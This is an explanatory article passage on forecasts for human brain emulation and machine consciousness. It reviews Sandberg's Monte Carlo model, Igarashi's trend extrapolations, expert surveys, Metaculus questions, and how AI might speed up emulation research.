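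Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model constrained by data from both scanners and by people's behaviour could become more detailed than either set of scans and rival recordings from inside the brain. This is plausible up to a point. If one scanner shows that two areas were active and the other shows two bursts 50 milliseconds apart, a model trained on many similar cases might infer which area was active first.

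But it can't recover differences that don't show up in either scanner's data or in behaviour. Even at millimetre resolution, each point in an MRI scan combines the activity of about 16,000 neurons. The team could test its proposal by checking whether the model predicts what individual neurons do in patients who already have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

IBM's *The brain in the machine* reports that Meta's TRIBE v2, an earlier model of this kind, can sometimes predict brain responses in people who were not in its training data. This is useful for medicine and research. It also suggests that the model has mainly learned what human brains have in common, since it has no information about those people's memories.

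If the Stanford project succeeds, its model will be a simulation, not an emulation. A functionalist would therefore have less reason to think the model is aware, however well it predicted how a brain responds to a film or to a treatment for depression.

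## Forecasts for emulation and machine awareness

Buttazzo and Kurzweil based their dates mainly on trends in computing. Later forecasters also had to guess how fast scanning and neuroscience will progress, and most expect the first human brain emulation well after 2040. Forecasts for machine awareness in general are earlier because they also include AI systems that don't copy a brain.

### Sandberg's model

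Sandberg (2014) made the most explicit calculation, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Sandberg, who wrote the 2008 report with Bostrom, used the Monte Carlo method, running 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen inputs to account for uncertainty.

In each run, the program first chooses how much detail an emulation needs, usually within one level of detailed electrophysiology (level 5 on the 2008 scale), and looks up the computing power required. It picks a computer budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then projects the future price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, to a random sample of historical data. The hardware counts as ready in the year when the budget buys enough computing power.

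In Sandberg's forecast, serious work on scanning a whole brain begins within the 30 years after 2014. It succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten, an estimate Sandberg based on projects like the sequencing of the human genome. Turning the scan into a working model starts in the same year, but the time it takes varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg thought this was the hardest input to estimate because it depends partly on luck and on whether researchers choose the right methods.

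The emulation arrives once the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. For example, in a scenario where the emulation requires 10²² FLOP/s and the hardware budget is $100 million, the hardware is ready once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If that happens in 2058, scanning succeeds in 2037 and neuroscience in 2055, the scenario's date for emulation is 2058.

Half of the successful scenarios produced an emulation before 2064, a quarter before 2053 and only 2.4 percent before 2040. Computers never became good enough in 20 percent of all scenarios, so the overall chance of an emulation before 2040 was about 2 percent.

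These results depend heavily on the curve for computing:

| Hardware assumption | Median date, if emulation succeeds | Chance before 2040, if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2064 | 2.4% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2059 | 10% |
| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | Close to zero |

With the older data, hardware never became good enough in 51 percent of scenarios, which lowers the overall chance by 2040 to about 5 percent. Assuming steady growth gives the latest dates because it follows the long-term trend and misses the faster progress around 2000.

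Several inputs to Sandberg's model now look wrong. Its median curve reaches 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations per second per dollar in 2100, whereas El Capitan provides about 3 × 10⁹. Reaching the 2100 figure would take average growth of about 1.7-fold a year, but recent growth for AI supercomputers has been about 1.3-fold a year. The model also assumes that an emulation can use the computer's full speed. If an emulation used only 1 percent of that speed, as CerebroSim did, sufficiently powerful hardware would arrive about 18 years later at 1.3-fold annual growth.

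Sandberg's maximum budget is too low by the standards of AI companies. Colossus cost seven times as much, and at the same rate of progress, spending that much would make the hardware available about seven years earlier. But the model leaves out the cost of scanning, and a human connectome would probably cost far more than the computer. It also leaves out memory, because Sandberg expected storage to be ready many years before processing power.

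Scanning might have begun in any of 30 years, and 12 of them have now passed without an industrial effort to scan a human brain. If each year was equally likely, that rules out 40 percent of the possible starting dates, including the earliest, which would have left the most time before 2040.

Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of the main scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Zanichelli, Schons and their colleagues would presumably put more weight on neuroscience, since they consider data the main barrier. Sandberg points out that which requirement comes last affects how much warning people would get. If hardware is last, working emulations of small animals should appear years before a human one, but if neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period with little visible progress.

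Sandberg urges great caution about the predictions because the inputs are largely his own guesses. The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can replace it and see how the predicted date changes.

### Extrapolating from several fields

Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, extrapolated progress in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomes and large-scale recordings of brain activity. The paper estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034, and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. A human simulation would probably come after 2044, and so after 2040 as well. The forecast is only for simulation and does not cover awareness.

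The mouse forecast can already be compared with progress so far. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) lists Igarashi as a co-author of the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku. That simulation has 9 million neurons, about 13 percent of the 70 million in a mouse's brain, so a simulation with the full number by 2034 looks plausible. Wiring it like a real mouse's brain would require a connectome that doesn't exist yet.

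*Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019) described a simulation of 6 billion neurons and predicted that the exascale computers of the 2020s could run realistic spiking simulations of the whole brain. Those computers arrived on schedule and have run simulations of 86 billion neurons, but with simplified cells and largely random connections.

### What neuroscientists expect

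Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience. The survey set a high standard for an emulation, whose behaviour had to be indistinguishable from the original brain's.

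Participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The median answers were:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median participant therefore gave even a mouse emulation less than a 10 percent chance by 2040. The dates for human emulation are coarse because participants had to choose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150.

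Their views on memory help explain the late dates. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. But most also thought that reading a memory from a scan would, in at least some cases, require knowing the types and locations of individual molecules.

Survey participants also considered a brain preserved so well that its structure and molecules stayed in place. They estimated the chance that scientists could in theory use it to make an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 percent if scientists knew how each type of cell behaved in that species but had never recorded from this particular brain, and 62 percent if they had detailed recordings from the living brain. Nobody knows how to make such recordings of a whole human brain, which is a problem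 for anyone who hopes to copy a specific person.

Only about 8 percent of the invited scientists replied. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, so probably few scientists chose to reply because of their views on emulation. But studying memory doesn't make someone good at forecasting technology, and Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and views on whether memories could be read from a preserved brain.

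### A few decades, or several

People who work on emulation are more optimistic. Schons thinks readers of his essay could plausibly live to see a human brain running on a computer, "likely in the next few decades". He means a virtual brain and body that behave like the real thing, and he expects this to need enormous investment. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, where a co-author of the 2025 survey works, also said that human emulation was probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues don't include preserving personality, so this timetable is not a prediction that anyone will be able to upload themselves.

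"A few decades" from 2026 would normally mean the 2050s or later. There is a more immediate disagreement about small animals. The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years (2029 to 2034). The median neuroscientist in the memory survey didn't expect even a worm emulation until about 2045. If the 2030s pass without a convincing emulation of a fly, the optimists' forecasts for humans will look much less plausible.

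The forecasting website Metaculus combines predictions from many people. In October 2025, the 173 forecasters on *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) had a central estimate of November 2073, close to Sandberg's date and about fifty years earlier than the neuroscientists'. The agreement with Sandberg isn't strong confirmation, since forecasters interested in emulation may well have read his work.

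### Digital minds of any kind

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people directly about machine awareness in February and March 2025. Respondents included AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and researchers who study digital minds. The survey defined a "digital mind" as any computer system that is capable of subjective experience and can be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human.

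The median participant thought there was a 20 percent chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. These figures cover every kind of computer system, so the 40 percent is not a forecast for brain emulation. Participants thought the different kinds had very different prospects:

| Type of system | Chance it could be conscious in principle | Chance it will be the first digital mind |
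|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, such as a language model | 70% | 50% |
| Brain simulation, including emulation | 88% | 15% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% |

(The figures are medians. The median chance that nobody will ever create a digital mind was 20 percent.)

Participants thought a brain simulation, if built, was the most likely of the three to be conscious, but they expected machine learning to produce consciousness first because companies are already investing heavily in it. Some cited the Human Brain Project as a reason to expect emulation much later, if at all.

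Caviola and Saad didn't ask for the chance of a conscious emulation by 2040, but their participants' answers allow a rough estimate. On average, participants gave 77 percent to a first digital mind of some kind, including 18 percentage points for brain simulation. Multiplying brain simulation's share of that total by the 40 percent chance of any digital mind by 2040 gives about 9 percent. This is probably too high, because participants expected emulation to take longer than machine learning. However, it leaves out any emulation that arrives by 2040 after another digital mind exists.

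Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably included too many people who take digital minds seriously. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 percent among researchers on AI and on digital minds, 35 percent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 percent among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. In a larger survey by Caviola, Noemi Dreksler and others, AI researchers and the American public both gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of AI with subjective experience.

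| Forecast | What must exist | Central date | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | A human emulation running in real time | 2064, if ever | About 2% |
| Igarashi | A cell-level simulation of a human brain | After 2044 | No figure, but probably later |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A human emulation with indistinguishable behaviour | 2125 | Below 10% |
| Metaculus | A full human emulation | 2073 | No figure |
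| Schons | A human emulation with a virtual body | The next few decades | No figure |
| Caviola and Saad | Any digital mind with roughly human welfare capacity | 2050 | 40% |

### Whether AI will speed up the work

Sandberg's model and Igarashi's trends don't account for the possibility that AI will suddenly speed up science. If thousands of copies of an AI could soon do all of neuroscientists' desk work, the forecast dates could be decades too late. AI already traces neurons in microscope images. More capable systems could also design experiments, write simulation software and fit models to recordings.

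How much time AI would save in developing emulation depends on how much of the work is physical. Suppose the work would take human scientists 40 years, with 30 spent on analysis, planning and programming, and 10 on experiments and construction that have to happen one after another. If AI did the first part 100 times faster, the total would fall to about 10 years. If the two parts took 20 years each, the same speedup would still leave a total of about 20 years.

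Some physical steps are hard to speed up. Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them. Studying how a mouse's memory changes over a month takes a month. Today's methods for mapping synapses also destroy the brain, so a team that later found it had failed to label an important molecule would have to start again with another brain. The team would almost certainly practise on mice first.

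Scanning a human brain would be a large industrial job even with perfect software. LICONN, a recent form of expansion microscopy, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and scanning a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres in a year would take 900,000 microscopes. Existing microscopes with faster optics collect data 56 times as quickly, but not yet at a high enough resolution. If engineers fixed the resolution, a one-year scan would need about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $3.2 billion at $200,000 each. That is far less than today's estimates for a human connectome, partly because it assumes that AI does the proofreading at almost no cost.

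The cost of working out the brain's learning rules is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many measurements it would take. One measurement might involve growing a neuron of a known type, stimulating it, preserving it and reading out its molecules. A million of these measurements might cost about $100 million, and 100 million might cost $5–10 billion. AI might make it possible to replace some of them with detailed simulations of the chemistry, but somebody would have to check the simulations against real neurons. Neurons in a dish also may not learn as they would in a brain.

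A superintelligent AI might complete all the steps of an emulation in about six months in the best case, and more plausibly in more than a year. The best case assumes that every stage works the first time, that simulations supply most of the learning rules, and that somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment and construction. It also assumes that a few months of tests on mice are enough, which seems optimistic for a model meant to stay sane for years.

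This estimate supports the view that physical work would prevent emulation from keeping up with a very rapid transition to advanced AI. It gives much less support to the view that emulation must come after 2040. If superintelligent AI arrived in 2033, a project planned to take one year could take five and still finish in 2038.

Even if brain emulation were technically possible, companies would have little commercial reason to hurry. Storing 1,700 terabytes of synapse data would take about 21,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip per hour, running one emulated person would cost about $42,000 an hour. The 41 Metaculus forecasters who estimated the price for the first emulation gave a lower central figure of $7,620 an hour, which is still many times a skilled worker's wage. AI good enough to make emulation possible would probably do the same work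 for much less. Prices would fall, however, and people might pay anyway out of curiosity or in the hope of surviving death.

Forecasters have doubted that mind uploading would soon follow advanced AI. In December 2024, the 49 people who answered *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* on Metaculus put the chance at 1.5 percent, with a range from 0.1 to 30 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, so it may be much less capable than the superintelligence in the optimistic timetable. Uploading means copying a particular person, so a generic emulation wouldn't count.

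A forecast for 2040 depends heavily on this dispute. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, the central estimate would add less than one percentage point to the chance of an uploaded person by 2040, while the top of the range would add 15 points.
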